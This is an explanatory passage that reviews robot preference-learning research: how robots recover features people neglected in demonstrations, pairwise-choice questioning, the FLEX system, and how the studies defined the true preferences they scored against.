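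The study also could not test whether the robot can tell a person who overlooks a feature from one who doesn't care about it. The researchers told all 12 participants at the start, and again before each condition, that the mug should stay level and low over the table and that the arm should avoid the laptop and anyone nearby, so nobody was free to be indifferent to any of these four objectives. The participants also had not given the original, flawed demonstrations, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could ask whether a feature matters before asking for demonstrations of it. That question alone might be enough for someone who knows the answer.

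### Asking people to choose between two movements

Someone who struggled to control the mug's distance from the laptop in the first demonstration may struggle just as much in the second. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, therefore replaced the extra demonstrations with choices, in which the robot shows two movements and the person picks the one they prefer.

Robots had learned from such choices before, usually starting from whatever the demonstrations seemed to show. This is a problem if the demonstrations were misleading. Suppose a robot watches an inattentive teacher and concludes that there is only a 10% probability that the laptop matters. Suppose also that each time the person chooses the path further from the laptop, the odds that it matters triple. The robot needs three such choices to reach 75%. If it had detected that the demonstrations were uninformative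 about the laptop and started at 50%, it would need only one.

The new method makes this correction for each feature. It keeps what the robot learned about features the person demonstrated consistently, discards what it learned about those they neglected, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights close to zero. It then picks the pair of movements for which the person's answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty the most. Because the robot is mainly uncertain about the neglected features, these movements tend to differ in them.

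The researchers tested 20 simulated combinations of a scene and the features a teacher had neglected. On average, the new method scored 13.0% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. Its biggest lead was 30.8%, after four questions in one scene where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. Because that was the best of many comparisons, the averages are a better guide to what a robot's owner could expect.

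The robot can also tell people which feature to focus on when they choose. In simulation, this helped at first, but when the teacher had neglected only one feature, scores later declined. This is because someone who considers only the laptop will always choose the path that keeps the mug further from it, even if that path takes hot coffee past their face. The robot learns that more distance from the laptop is better, but not what the person would give up for it.

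A study with another 12 people tested both changes. In each of four conditions, participants watched movements on a screen and answered ten questions about each of two neglected features. Correcting the starting point and naming the feature each improved the learned reward function, and they worked best together. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer, but people did not clearly prefer this version. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features.

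Merker and colleagues also found that these people rated the physical demand of choosing at 3.8 out of 100, while the earlier group rated that of guiding the arm at 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 compared with 24.2, was not statistically significant. Choosing on a screen may therefore suit people who find it tiring or impossible to guide an arm, but it does not let them feel how firmly the robot would hold them or how close it would seem.

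As before, the researchers told participants the four objectives. Participants gave no demonstrations. Instead, a program simulated a teacher who ignored one feature, and the researchers told the robot which one. The study shows that people can answer well-chosen questions about goals they have been given. It does not test whether the robot can identify what real people neglected, or whether their answers would reveal goals of their own.

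### What counted as the right answer

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, another system that combines words with demonstrations. People's corrections determine which features matter, and demonstrations determine how much weight each one gets. A language model can respond to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding the laptop as a feature, extending it to electronics in general, and removing a bowl that doesn't matter. To score a robot that infers preferences, researchers need to know what the person really wanted, so they chose a preference in advance and calculated an ideal path from it. Twelve people then typed corrections while comparing the robot's path with the ideal one.

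The table shows what the people in these studies did and how the researchers defined the truth.

| What people did | What counted as the true preference |
|---|---|
| Typed what they would want in several household situations | Lists of relevant features that the same people had corrected by hand |
| Guided an arm according to a given preference | That preference |
| Guided an arm after hearing four objectives | The four objectives, weighted equally |
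| Chose between movements after hearing four objectives | A reward function based on those objectives |
| Typed corrections to a simulated robot | A preset preference, shown as an ideal path |

In every case, someone had put the main content of the preference into words before the test began. A person may leave "stay away from electronics" unstated because they forget it or think it is too obvious to mention, but they could state it. The studies therefore provide little evidence about preferences that people have never noticed in themselves, such as liking a robot arm to slow down near their hand.

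Tests on preferences the researchers already know can at least eliminate bad methods, since a method that cannot recover one of these is unlikely to recover a preference that nobody knows. The work is also useful because people often leave preferences unstated. The students in Bond and colleagues' study failed to mention more than half of their own objectives, and a robot that correctly guessed the rest would save people a lot of explaining.

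But the methods that help with these preferences may not help with harder ones. A language model is useful because it has learned what people usually want, and the FLEX paper acknowledges that this doesn't work for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also ignores information about degree in a correction. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", the program registers that the laptop matters but not that it should matter more.

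A formula meant to represent a person's true preference can also differ from what the person would want on seeing the result. Merker and colleagues had a real robot arm carry a knife past a stove in a kitchen. The program measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and still register as well clear of it. A person standing in the kitchen would have judged the distance from the edge. If the researchers had scored the robot only by the formula, they would have missed this difference.

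Researchers could do without a formula by letting people judge the outcome, as Basu and colleagues did when they had drivers ride as passengers. Someone could teach a robot without being given any objectives, then compare several unlabelled robots: one trained on their demonstrations, one on their instructions, one on both and one on another person's teaching. If they consistently preferred the robot trained on both, it would have learned something about them that neither source contained alone, even if they could not say what it was.

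### Finding a preference by trying things out

People may not know what they want from a robot until they have seen what it can do. When they customise one, they look more closely at behaviours that interest them and skip those that don't. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) used these choices to learn which features of the robot's behaviour people care about, so neither the users nor the researchers have to name the features first.

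Learning features from the movements a person browses suits hard-to-describe preferences better than starting with a predefined list. The questions in *Asking Smarter Questions* all concern features that someone had already defined. A person browsing movements might keep returning to those in which the arm slows down near their hand, and a program could learn to group these before anyone had named what they share.

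It is harder to say whether a preference found this way existed beforehand. People may look at a movement because it is unusual, then come to like it because it is familiar or because they picked it. The experiments with swapped photographs suggest that people's belief that they chose something can affect their later choices. This may not matter to someone deciding how a robot should behave in their own home, as long as they are still happy with the result a few weeks later. It matters more if a manufacturer chooses which movements they see first.

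The movements a robot offers also limit which preferences people can discover. If the arm always approaches a person's hand at the same speed, the person can view many movements without finding out that they would like it to slow down.
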